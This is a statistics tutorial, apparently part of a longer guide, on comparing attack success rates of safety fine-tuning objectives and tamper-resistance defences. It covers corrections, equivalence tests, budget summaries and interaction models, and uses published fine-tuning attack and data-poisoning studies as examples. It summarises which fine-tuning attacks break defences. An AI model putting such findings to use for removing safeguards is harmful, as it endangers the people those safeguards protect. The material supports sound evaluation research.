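The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive across a set of tests. For 15 independent tests at the 5% level, it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%. The 15 pairs share the same six rates, which lowers it to about 37% when the rates are equally precise. Repeating the comparisons on four independent datasets raises it to about 84%. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and found a significant difference within at least one of the six pairs in 19% of repetitions.

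The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of 15 p-values has to be below 0.0033. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. Researchers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Suppose these are the six smallest of 15:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
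|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.05/15 = 0.0033 | Significant |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.05/14 = 0.0036 | Significant |
| 3 | 0.0036 | 0.05/13 = 0.0038 | Significant |
| 4 | 0.0041 | 0.05/12 = 0.0042 | Significant |
| 5 | 0.0130 | 0.05/11 = 0.0045 | Not significant; stop |
| 6 | 0.0310 | – | Not significant |

Without a correction, all six p-values would be significant, but only the first two would be with Bonferroni. If they were instead the smallest of 60 p-values, only the first would be significant under Holm's method. The number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. Searching four datasets for any difference between objectives involves 60 comparisons, even if the paper reports only the most striking.

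Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after correction with either method. One of those three was no longer significant under a different but equally defensible statistical model, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033. A result that close to the threshold is weak evidence, whether or not it is significant.

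Applying a Bonferroni correction for 15 pairs raises the number of training runs needed to detect a 1.7-point gap from 22 to about 40 per objective.

A single comparison planned in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers might state before training that their main question is whether DPO and SFT differ on one dataset at the largest budget, test that at the 5% level, and label everything else exploratory. They can't choose the pair after seeing the results, because if six equally safe objectives each have a standard error of 1 point, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by 2.5 points on average by chance. Researchers who only compare each alternative with SFT have five tests to correct for instead of 15.

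### Showing that two objectives are about equally safe

A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. If the interval runs from −3 to 5 points, the data are compatible with both no difference and a 5-point difference. A non-significant result therefore doesn't prove that the two objectives are equally safe, and small, uninformative studies are the most likely to produce one.

To show that two objectives are about equally safe, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. They then carry out two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap above the margin and one to rule out a gap as large in the opposite direction. Both succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end.) With a margin of 2 points, four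 studies might give:

| Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −1.1 to 2.1 | −0.8 to 1.8 | Equivalent |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | −2.0 to 3.0 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Inconclusive |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.7 to 1.7 | Different, but by too little to matter |
| 4.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 to 5.8 | 2.5 to 5.5 | Different by more than the margin |

The first two studies measured the same gap, and neither found a significant difference, but only the first is evidence of equivalence. The third shows that a real difference can still fall within the equivalence margin.

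The margin has to be based on the decision being made. A developer might ask how many extra points of ASR would be enough to reject an objective that performs better on the main task. The margin also has to be set before seeing the interval, because it is always possible to find one wide enough to contain the interval afterward. A developer who only needs to know that a new objective isn't much less safe than the old one needs only a single one-sided test.

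Showing that two objectives are equally safe takes many runs. If the true gap is zero and runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a 2-point margin requires about 18 runs per objective, even with unlimited prompts. Most fine-tuning studies have too few runs to support a claim of equal safety, and their comparisons should be reported as inconclusive.

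### Tests or intervals

Many statisticians would rather drop the word "significant" and report the size of each effect with an interval. They object that p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are almost the same evidence, yet a 0.05 threshold makes only the first significant. This objection is largely right. A developer can see from an interval of 0.3 to 7.7 points that the gap might be trivial or large, but can't see that from "p = 0.03" alone.

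But intervals alone don't remove the problem. Readers often just check whether an interval includes zero, which for the usual normal interval is the same as a significance test. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, warns against this habit and recommends using intervals to weigh the strength of evidence. Multiple comparisons affect intervals too. Of 15 intervals at the 95% level, 0.75 will miss their true values on average, and the one furthest from zero is especially likely to overstate the difference. Researchers can widen all 15 by using a multiplier of 2.94 instead of 1.96.

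Bouthillier and colleagues suggest another measure of effect size, the probability that one method beats the other when each is trained once. They call a result meaningful only if the whole interval for this probability is above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. If the standard deviation across runs is 2 points, a probability of 75% corresponds to a gap of about 1.9 points. This measure suits a developer who will train only one model, because it shows how often the objective with the lower average ASR would produce the less safe model.

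A comparison of two objectives should first report the gap between them and its interval. A statistical test is useful when researchers have to make a yes-or-no decision or sort through many pairs, provided they fixed the threshold, the number of comparisons and any equivalence margin before looking at the results.

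## Condensing results at several budgets into one number

The comparisons so far have held the data budget fixed. When a study covers several budgets, each objective has an attack success rate (ASR) at each one. Researchers usually reduce these rates to one number, and how they do so can determine which objective looks safer.

Take two invented objectives, A and B, at six data budgets:

| Tokens | 25k | 50k | 100k | 200k | 400k | 800k |
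|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with A | 6% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| ASR with B | 9% | 9% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 10% | 10% |

A is safer up to 200k tokens and then gets rapidly worse, while B hardly changes. Six summaries of these curves are in common use:

| Summary | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-average | 9.5% | 9.5% | What is the mean ASR if every tested budget counts equally? |
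| Area under the curve, linear axis | 11.9% | 9.8% | What is the mean ASR if every token between 25k and 800k counts equally? |
| Area under the curve, logarithmic axis | 9.0% | 9.5% | What is the mean ASR if every doubling of the data counts equally? |
| Rate at the largest budget | 18% | 10% | How harmful is the model after the most training tested? |
| Maximum rate | 18% | 10% | How harmful does the model get at any tested budget? |
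| Budget needed to reach 10% | 283k | 400k | How much data does it take to reach a given level of harm? |

The macro-average gives a tie, the logarithmic area favours A, and the other four favour B.

To compute an area, researchers join neighbouring points with straight lines, multiply the average height of each piece by its width, add the pieces and divide by the total width. On a linear axis, the calculation for A is

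(25 × 6 + 50 × 6.5 + 100 × 7.5 + 200 × 10 + 400 × 15) / 775 ≈ 11.9

where the widths are in thousands of tokens. On a logarithmic axis each doubling has the same width, so the area is the plain average of the five heights, (6 + 6.5 + 7.5 + 10 + 15) / 5 = 9.0. A logarithmic axis has no zero, which means that this summary has to leave out the model before fine-tuning.

### The choice of budgets is a weighting

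The macro-average and both areas are weighted means of the same six rates. Only the weights differ:

| Tokens | 25k | 50k | 100k | 200k | 400k | 800k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-average | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Linear area | 2% | 5% | 10% | 19% | 39% | 26% |
| Logarithmic area | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The linear area gives almost two thirds of the weight to the two largest budgets. The macro-average looks neutral, but its result depends on which budgets the researchers happened to test. With other lists of budgets, the same two curves give:

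| Budgets tested | Macro-average of A | Macro-average of B |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 25k to 400k | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| 100k to 800k | 11.3% | 9.8% |
| 200k, 400k, 600k and 800k | 13.3% | 9.9% |

(The last row uses linearly interpolated rates of 15% and 10% at 600k.) A researcher who stopped at 400k tokens would call A safer, and one who started at 100k would call B safer. An area depends less on how densely researchers sampled each part of the curve, but it still depends on where the curve starts and ends.

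Doubling the budget each time is a sensible way to cover a wide range, but it puts most of the measurements near the start. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked models protected by six defences and saved 21 checkpoints per run, spaced roughly logarithmically from step 1 to step 3,375. If the spacing were exactly logarithmic, about 15 of the 21 would fall in the first tenth of training. A plain average of the checkpoints would mostly have described models very early in training, but the study plots whole curves instead.

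### Averages over attack settings

The same problem arises when researchers average over attacks. TAR's developers tested it against 28 fine-tuning attacks and reported the mean result as its security performance. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 used the same approach and dataset with different settings, such as the learning rate or batch size. Only two used the less resource-intensive fine-tuning method that reliably broke the defence.

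In an invented example, the two successful attacks raise accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 60% and the other 26 leave it at 25%, the level of guessing. The mean is 27.5%, which makes the defence look almost perfect, although anyone who picks the right method defeats it. Averaging within each method first and then across the two methods gives 42.5%, and the maximum is 60%. Qi and colleagues accept that average performance can be useful to know, but say that a proper average has to account for such clusters of similar attacks. For security, they would emphasise the worst case.

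A single unusual condition can also decide an average. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, tested a defence that penalises weight changes in directions likely to damage safety. One of their comparisons varied the share of harmful examples in the training data and averaged the resulting harmfulness rates. These are the rates for AsFT, for its closest rival, Safe LoRA, and for plain SFT:

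| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsFT | 1.6% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 4.08% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 4.2% | 20.0% | 6.76% |
| Plain SFT | 2.4% | 16.4% | 17.6% | 24.4% | 46.8% | 21.52% |

AsFT's lead over Safe LoRA comes entirely from the 20% column. Without that column, Safe LoRA has the lower average, at 3.45% compared with 3.60% for AsFT. Safe LoRA's jump at 20% may be real, since heavier contamination is a harder test. But the rate for plain SFT also nearly doubles there, and Safe LoRA corrects a model after ordinary fine-tuning, so one unlucky SFT run could have raised both figures.

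A second comparison, over five data budgets from 500 to 2,500 examples, gives stronger support for AsFT. AsFT averaged 3.2% and Safe LoRA 6.2%. AsFT had the lower rate at every budget except 500 examples, where it scored 4.0% and Safe LoRA 2.8%. Neither table gives intervals, so readers can't tell how much of either lead might be chance.

### The largest budget and the maximum

The rate at the largest budget is easy to understand and suits a claim about prolonged training, but it leaves out everything that happened earlier and depends on where the researchers stopped. In *Panacea* (2025), a model fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful kept a fairly low harmfulness score for most of the run. The score rose sharply only in the last few hundred steps, so a study that ended before then would have reported little damage.

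Harmfulness can also peak early. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that harmfulness was highest after fine-tuning on about 50 to 100 selected harmless examples and declined with larger selections, possibly because these contained more examples with no bearing on safety. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241. The model's score on general tests also fell, from 0.455 to 0.255, so harmfulness may have declined partly because the model could no longer give useful answers.

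When all the curves level off at the same height, the last point doesn't distinguish them. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models in that study finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. The defences made almost no difference against an attacker willing to train that long, but the final rates don't show whether any of them delayed the damage.

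An attacker who can stop at any time will keep the most harmful checkpoint, so the maximum reflects that threat more closely. But the maximum is biased upward, as described earlier for the best result of a search. If the true rate is the same at all six budgets and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest of the six will be 2.5 points too high on average. As before, retesting the chosen checkpoint on new prompts corrects this.

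### The budget needed to reach a set rate

A threshold summary reverses the question. Researchers fix a level of harm and report how much training it takes to get there, which is a natural measure of what an attack costs. The ranking can depend on the level they choose:

| Threshold | A reaches it at | B reaches it at |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 200k tokens | 25k tokens or fewer |
| 10% | about 283k tokens | 400k tokens |
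| 12% | 400k tokens | more than 800k tokens, if ever |

(The 283k comes from a straight line on the logarithmic axis; a linear axis would give 300k.) B looks worse at a threshold of 8% and better at 10% or 12%.

Noise makes flat curves cross thresholds too early. Suppose an objective's true ASR is 9% at all six budgets and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2 points. At least one of the six measurements will reach 10% in 89% of studies, even though the true rate never does. Requiring the measured ASR to be above the threshold at two successive budgets reduces this problem, as does fitting a smooth curve first.

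If a run never reaches the threshold, its crossing budget is censored, meaning that researchers know only that it is larger than the largest budget they tested. Suppose three of five runs reach 10% at 200k, 300k and 400k tokens, and the other two have not reached it by 800k. Leaving out those two gives a mean of 300k, which is far too low because it excludes the safest runs. Counting them as 800k gives a mean of 500k, which is still too low. The median is 400k however much data the unfinished runs would have needed, so it is a better summary whenever more than half the runs cross. Otherwise, researchers can report the share of runs that crossed by each budget.

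*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares defences by the mean number of training steps, over three seeds, until a model scores above 60% on hazardous biology questions or breaks down. At the lowest learning rate, several defences have an entry of exactly 510 steps, with final scores from 31% to 56%. These runs appear to have hit a limit on training without reaching 60%. Their entries are identical although one model had barely moved from its starting score and another was close to 60%.

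Another entry in the same table is 223 ± 248 steps, with a mean final score of 57%. Runs of 80, 80 and 510 steps would give 223 ± 248, so the mean step count may combine two quick successes with one run that never succeeded. Breakdowns also make the step counts harder to compare. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model and one protected by SpecDef, the defence that Rosati and colleagues propose, both have an entry of 10 steps. By then the undefended model had passed 60%, but the protected one had broken down and scored about 20%. The table marks breakdowns with a symbol, but a reader who compares only the step counts would treat a successful attack and a failed one as equal.

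Claims that a defence survived a certain budget are also censored. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The models resisted fine-tuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. These figures are a lower limit on the budget an attacker would need with the attacks they tried.

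### The standard error of an average over budgets

Six measurements seem to promise a much more precise average than one. How much they help depends on whether their errors are independent. If each of m budgets has a standard error of s and the errors at any two budgets have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the mean = (s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the design effect from the section on prompts in several wordings. With six budgets and s = 2 points, the standard error of the mean is 0.8 points if ρ = 0, 1.5 if ρ = 0.5 and 1.8 if ρ = 0.8. Adding budgets barely reduces the standard error when the correlation is high. At ρ = 0.8, going from six budgets to 21 lowers it from 1.83 to 1.80 points.

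In fine-tuning studies, results at different budgets tend to be correlated, because researchers usually send the same prompts at every budget and often take all the checkpoints from one training run.

The figures assumed in the section on training runs show the size of the problem. They were an ASR near 7%, a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, and 200 prompts answered once each. If the effects of the run and the prompts are the same at every budget, six budgets give:

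| Design | Standard error of the six-budget mean |
|---|---|
| New training run and new prompts at each budget | 1.1 points |
| New training run at each budget, same prompts | 1.5 points |
| Six checkpoints of one run, same prompts | 2.4 points |

Treating all 1,200 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points in every case. For the last design, which also takes the least compute, the interval would be less than a third as wide as it should be. A single budget would have a standard error of 2.7 points, so the other five add very little information about the objective's general level. The 2.4-point standard error is an upper bound, because real checkpoints from one run share only some of their random variation.

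Training a new model for each budget takes 1,575k tokens in this example, against 800k for one run with checkpoints. The two methods also measure slightly different things, because training schedules usually change the learning rate during a run. The 25k checkpoint of an 800k run is therefore not the model that a developer with 25k tokens would produce. Zloczower and colleagues note that their early checkpoints don't show how little training a shorter attack would need, because those checkpoints came from the warm-up phase of a schedule set for the full run.

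The simplest correct interval comes from summarising each run before doing any statistics. Suppose three runs of objective A have six-budget averages of 8.0%, 9.5% and 11.0%. Their mean is 9.5% and their standard deviation 1.5 points, so the t interval is

9.5% ± 4.30 × 1.5/√3 = 5.8% to 13.2%

ρ does not need to be estimated, because each run contributes one number. The same procedure works for an area or a maximum, and for a crossing budget if every run crosses. To include uncertainty from the choice of prompts, a bootstrap has to resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's results at all budgets together. Correlation between budgets is less of a problem when estimating the change from one budget to another, because shared errors partly cancel. Tests for diverging curves use this cancellation.

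### The spread across budgets is not an error

Some papers report an average over budgets with a "±" that is the standard deviation of the results across budgets. For the two invented objectives, this would give 9.5 ± 4.7 for A and 9.5 ± 0.4 for B. These figures show that A's curve is steep and B's is flat, but not how precisely either average was measured. A's standard deviation would still be 4.7 points with unlimited prompts and training runs.

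Dividing by √6 to get a "standard error" makes the problem worse. This gives 1.9 points for A and 0.2 for B, but it treats the six budgets as a random sample from a population of budgets. The researchers chose them deliberately, and a repeat of the study would use the same six. B's "standard error" is tiny even though its average might come from one training run and 200 prompts.

O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks on each model, two that updated all the weights and two that trained a small set of added ones. Their plots show the mean, with a shaded band extending one standard deviation either side. The band shows how much the attacks differed, not how precisely the study measured their mean. Zloczower and colleagues found that harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average over 72 defended runs, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. Those runs covered four models, six defences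 and three learning rates with one seed each, so the range reflects both real differences between conditions and an unknown amount of random variation.

### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, make the area under a curve their main measure. They object that most studies test a model only before and after an attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, but both may finish in the same state. Their tamper resistance integral (TRI) is

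TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt

from the start of the attack to its last step. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its mean accuracy on three general tests. The published values correspond to the area divided by the length of the attack, so they lie between 0 and 1. Each attack lasts 500 steps, with a measurement every 100 steps, and the score combines four attacks.

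The TRI multiplies safety and capability before integrating so that a model gets credit only for being safe and capable at the same time. A model that is perfectly safe but useless in the first half of an attack, and fully capable but unsafe in the second half, has a TRI of zero. Integrating safety and capability separately would give two areas of 0.5, with a product of 0.25.

The product still doesn't show which of the two quantities was low, since 0.8 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.8 give the same score. It also penalises defences meant to ruin the model's capability during an attack, even when they leave the attacker with nothing useful. The TRI therefore suits a definition of resistance that requires the model to stay useful throughout.

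Dahlgren and Muhamed rank eleven models by TRI. A Llama 3 model defended by latent adversarial training is third (0.321), followed by the undefended Llama 3.2 3B (0.320) and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B (0.316). They give no intervals for the ranking, yet they conclude that the defended model outperforms the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, which it leads by 0.005.

Each measurement used 100 fixed questions per benchmark, which allows a rough estimate of the error. Suppose a model has a safety of 0.50 and a capability of 0.64, for a product of 0.32. The standard errors are about 0.050 for safety, from 100 questions, and 0.028 for capability, from 300. The standard error of the product at one checkpoint is then

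√((0.64 × 0.050)² + (0.50 × 0.028)²) ≈ 0.035

Averaging over six checkpoints and four attacks reduces the standard error, but all 24 measurements use the same questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls only to about 0.025. Part of the error cancels when comparing models, because they all answered the same questions. If the correlation between two models is 0.5, the standard error of their difference is also about 0.025, which is five times the gap of 0.005 and 25 times the gap between third and fourth place.

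Variation in training comes on top of this. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size, the number of examples in each training step, the TRI of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.314 to 0.292. They consider this small because the eleven models range from 0.145 to 0.358. It is small enough to leave the top and bottom of the ranking well apart. But a score of 0.292 would put the undefended model below a Llama 3 model with another defence, representation rerouting, which scored 0.297 and ranked lower in the original list. (A fair comparison would also rerun the defended model with the smaller batch.)

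### When an average is the right summary

An average is still useful to a company that sells fine-tuning, because its customers have different amounts of data and it cares about the average harm across them. Each budget should be weighted by the share of customers who use it. If 30% of customers train on 25k tokens, 25% on 50k, 20% on 100k, 15% on 200k, 7% on 400k and 3% on 800k, the weighted ASR is 7.3% for A and 9.3% for B. A is the safer choice for this company, even though it does much worse at the largest budget.

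An average can also show benefits that don't appear in a maximum. Hossain and colleagues report both, and say that the average over malicious attacks partly reflects how much searching an attacker might need to do. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the post-trained version averaged 0.76 and the base version 0.84, while their maxima were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. The CRL defence barely changed the worst case for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.87 against 0.88) but lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, which would matter to developers who weaken a model by accident. Each of these averages is calculated from the highest scores in a search, so it still has the upward bias of a maximum.

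Choosing an average in advance also limits selective reporting. A researcher who tests for a difference at each of six budgets has up to a 26% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent, and can then present the most favourable budget as the main result. A planned average needs only one test. If the gap between two objectives is about the same at every budget, averaging preserves the gap and reduces the noise.

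When the gap between two objectives changes sign across budgets, as it does for A and B, averaging reduces noise but also discards the most useful information, namely which objective is safer at each budget. Equal averages don't show that two objectives are equally safe at any particular budget, so researchers who report an average should print the rate at each budget next to it.

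## Testing whether objectives diverge as data grows

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that their six training objectives give similar attack success rates after training on 25,000 to 50,000 tokens but diverge sharply at 200,000 to 400,000. Statisticians call this an interaction: the gap between objectives depends on the data budget. An interaction needs its own test, because separate tests at a small and a large budget do not measure how much the gap changed.

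### How much the gap changed

Suppose SFT and DPO give these rates, each with an independent standard error of 1.2 points:

| | 50k tokens | 400k tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7% | 12% |
| DPO | 6% | 8% |
| Gap | 1 point | 4 points |

Each gap has a standard error of √(1.2² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.7 points. The gap at 400k is significant (p = 0.02) and the gap at 50k is not (p = 0.56), so it is tempting to conclude that the objectives diverge. But the gap grew by 3 points, and that change contains the errors of all four rates:

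standard error of the change = √(4 × 1.2²) = 2.4 points

The 95% interval for the change is −1.7 to 7.7 points (p = 0.21), so the true gap could be the same at both budgets.

This is the earlier mistake of comparing which results are significant. Gelman and Stern (2006) named it in their title, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. The mistake isn't limited to borderline p-values. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. If they come from two equally precise experiments, a test of the difference between the two effects gives p ≈ 0.28.

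The error is common. In *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) found 157 articles in leading journals that compared two effects and could have made the error, and 79 of them did. Nieuwenhuis et al. were convinced that the correct test would have been significant anyway in about a third of those 79. A later survey, *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, found that researchers who needed an interaction test ran one only 29% of the time.

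The claim that the objectives are similar at small budgets also needs evidence. In the example, the 90% interval for the gap at 50k runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points, so an equivalence test with a 2-point margin would fail. The interval nearly reaches the 4-point gap measured at 400k. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) reports small effects more carefully. The researchers fitted a mixed logistic model, used equivalence tests to rule out twofold changes in the odds for three factors, and noted that smaller effects remained possible.

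Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change requires a standard error of about 1.1 points, which takes roughly five times as much data at every point as in the example. Using the same prompts throughout reduces the standard error because shared errors cancel. If every pair of the four rates has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the change falls from 2.4 to 1.7 points. Ordinary error bars around each curve do not reflect this correlation, so readers can't use them to judge whether the curves diverge.

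When each training run provides checkpoints at both budgets, researchers can compute the rise in ASR for each run and compare the rises. If ASR rises by 3, 5 and 7 points in three SFT runs and by 1, 2 and 3 points in three DPO runs, the mean rises differ by 3 points, with a t interval of −0.6 to 6.6. This test needs no further modelling, but it uses only two budgets.

### A mixed logistic model

A regression can use every budget at once. For yes-or-no scores, the usual choice is a logistic model, which fits a straight line to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 10% has odds of 0.10/0.90 ≈ 0.11 and log-odds of −2.2. Log-odds can take any value, so the line never predicts a rate below 0% or above 100%.

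Let p be the probability that a response succeeds, and let x be the number of doublings of the data since 50k tokens, so that x is −1 at 25k, 0 at 50k and 3 at 400k. The model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x + u + v + w + z·x

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Log-odds of success at 50k tokens, with a separate value for each objective |
| b | Slope: the change in log-odds each time the data doubles, also separate for each objective |
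| u | How much more or less likely than usual this prompt is to succeed |
| v | The same for this attack wording |
| w | How far this training run lies above or below the average for its objective at 50k |
| z | How much steeper or flatter this run's line is than the average for its objective |

The first two terms are fixed effects, which are quantities the researchers want to know for these particular objectives. The other four are random effects. The model treats the prompts as a sample from a larger population, assumes their effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and estimates the standard deviation. It does the same for wordings and runs. This allows conclusions to extend to new prompts and runs. With only five wordings, treating them as fixed effects is often better.

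Researchers often leave out z. If the checkpoints at different budgets come from the same runs, leaving out z assumes that every run with a given objective has the same slope, and the interval for the slope difference can be far too narrow. If each budget has its own training runs, z is unnecessary. Some prompts may also become risky under only one objective. If so, the model needs a separate prompt effect for each objective.

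The test for divergence is the difference between the two objectives' slopes, b. The four rates in the example give a slope of about 0.20 for SFT and 0.10 for DPO, a difference of 0.095 before rounding. Since e^0.095 ≈ 1.10, each doubling of the data multiplies the odds ratio (the SFT odds divided by the DPO odds) by about 1.10, raising it from 1.18 at 50k to 1.57 at 400k. The 95% interval for the slope difference is −0.13 to 0.32, which includes zero.

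Before comparing pairs of objectives, researchers can run a single test of whether any of the six slopes differ by comparing a model with one common slope against a model with six separate slopes. Software for mixed logistic models usually computes p-values from a normal distribution, which makes them too small with three or five runs per objective, for the same reason that 1.96 is too small a multiplier for a t interval.

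### Graded scores

A logistic model needs yes-or-no scores, so converting graded ratings for it discards information. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) counts any harmfulness rating above 1 as a successful attack, so a mildly harmful response counts as much as an extremely harmful one. The study therefore also fits a separate model to the ratings. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) similarly analyses attack success using a mixed logistic model with random effects for prompts and annotators, then checks the result with an ordinal regression on the five-point ratings, which uses their order without assuming equal steps between them. The most and least vulnerable models were the same in both analyses.

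For scores between 0 and 1, *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* suggests beta regression, but the beta distribution excludes scores of exactly 0 or 1, and a refusal usually scores exactly 0. One solution is a two-part model, with a logistic regression for whether the score is above zero and a second regression for the size of the nonzero scores. A simpler option is linear regression with clustered standard errors. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) analysed StrongREJECT scores this way in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, clustering by prompt. To support a claim about training objectives, the standard errors would also have to account for variation between runs.

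### When percentage points and log-odds disagree

A linear model tests whether the gap changes in percentage points, while a logistic model tests whether the odds ratio changes. When rates are low, the two can give different answers:

| Rates at 50k (DPO, SFT) | Rates at 400k (DPO, SFT) | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4% | 4%, 7.8% | 2.0 → 3.8 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| 1%, 3% | 5%, 7% | 2.0 → 2.0 | 3.1 → 1.4 |
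| 1%, 3% | 6%, 9% | 2.0 → 3.0 | 3.1 → 1.5 |

In the top row, the objectives diverge in points but not in log-odds. In the middle row, they stay equally far apart in points but converge in log-odds. In the bottom row, they diverge on one scale and converge on the other.

A small change in log-odds moves a rate p by about p(1 − p) times that change. An increase of 0.1 in log-odds adds 0.2 points to a rate of 2% but 0.9 points to a rate of 10%. If extra data multiplies the odds by the same factor under both objectives, the objective that started with the higher rate gains more points, so the gap between them widens.

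A company estimating how many harmful requests its model will fulfil needs percentage points, because the expected number depends on the absolute rate. Log-odds are more useful for testing whether an objective changes how strongly additional data affects a model. Researchers should choose the main scale before seeing the results and report the other one too. If one objective is safer with little data and the other with a lot, the choice of scale does not matter, because the curves cross on any scale that preserves the order of the rates.

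A logistic model can also give results in percentage points. Researchers should predict the success rate for prompts across the whole distribution, average the predictions at each budget, and then compute the gaps. Setting the random effects to zero instead gives the rate for a typical prompt rather than the average over all prompts. For example, if prompts vary with a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale and a typical prompt has a 2.9% chance of success, the average ASR is about 9.5%, because a minority of easy prompts raises the mean.

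### Curves that are not straight

The model above assumes that log-odds change by the same amount with every doubling. The invented objective A from the previous section, whose ASR rose from 6% at 25k tokens to 18% at 800k, violates this assumption. An ordinary least-squares line through its six log-odds understates how sharply the curve turns upward, giving 9.8% at 200k, where the actual rate is 8%, and 15.1% at 800k, where it is 18%.

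Differences can also appear and then disappear. When Murphy and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of epochs and the share of harmful data, all their attacks gave similarly low harmfulness at one extreme and similarly high harmfulness at the other, but differed in between. A study covering only the lower half of such a range would find divergence, and one covering only the upper half would find convergence. A single slope fitted to the whole range could miss both.

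Researchers can model curved trends by adding a squared term or a smooth curve, or by giving each objective its own value at each budget. The last option assumes nothing about the curve's shape, but with six objectives and six budgets it has 25 interaction terms, and a joint test of all 25 has little power to detect one specific pattern. If the hypothesis is that objectives differ more at large budgets, a planned contrast is better. For example, researchers could decide in advance to compare the average gap between objectives at 200k and 400k with the average gap at 25k and 50k.

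Researchers have to choose which budgets to compare before seeing the curves. Suppose the true gap is the same at six budgets and each measured gap has an independent standard error of 1.7 points. The largest and smallest measured gaps will differ by 4.3 points on average, more than the 3-point change in the example. In about 37% of studies, at least one pair of budgets will show a "significant" change. A researcher who decides which budgets are "small" and which are "large" after looking at the plot has made many of these comparisons without counting them.

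### Uses in AI evaluation

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mostly harmless datasets in which up to 2% of the examples were harmful. After each of five epochs, they measured how much the harmfulness score had risen and regressed the rise on the logarithm of model size. On the dataset of harmful questions and answers, the score rose more for larger models, with a slope of 0.063 after five epochs (standard error 0.020).

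They then tested whether the effect of model size depended on the share of harmful data. For that dataset, the interaction coefficient was 0.074 after one epoch (p = 0.001) and close to zero from the third epoch on. For a dataset of politically biased articles, the coefficient changed sign, from 0.048 after one epoch (p = 0.018) to −0.076 after three (p = 0.010). A researcher who had measured only one epoch could have reported either result as a clear finding.

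Bowen and colleagues conclude that the results do not generally support an interaction. They call this an important negative finding, though they warn that the analysis was exploratory. The evidence for no interaction is weaker than their conclusion suggests. After five epochs on the harmful questions, the estimate was 0.003 with a standard error of 0.021, so the 95% interval is −0.038 to 0.044. If the logarithms are natural, the upper limit would make the effect of model size about three times as strong at 2% harmful data as at 0.5%. The standard errors are also hard to assess, because Bowen and colleagues describe them as clustered by model in the text but by model series in the table captions. There are 24 models but only eight series, which is few for clustered standard errors.

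The same study corrects for a choice made after seeing the data. The researchers singled out one of eight model series, Gemma 2, because its larger models seemed less vulnerable, so its raw slope was likely to be too extreme. To correct for this, they assumed that the slopes of all eight series came from one normal distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. After five epochs, the corrected slope on the harmful questions was still negative, with a 96% probability that the true slope was below zero. On a third dataset, of insecure code, that probability was only 64%. The same method would suit a study that singles out one of six objectives because its curve looks unusually flat.

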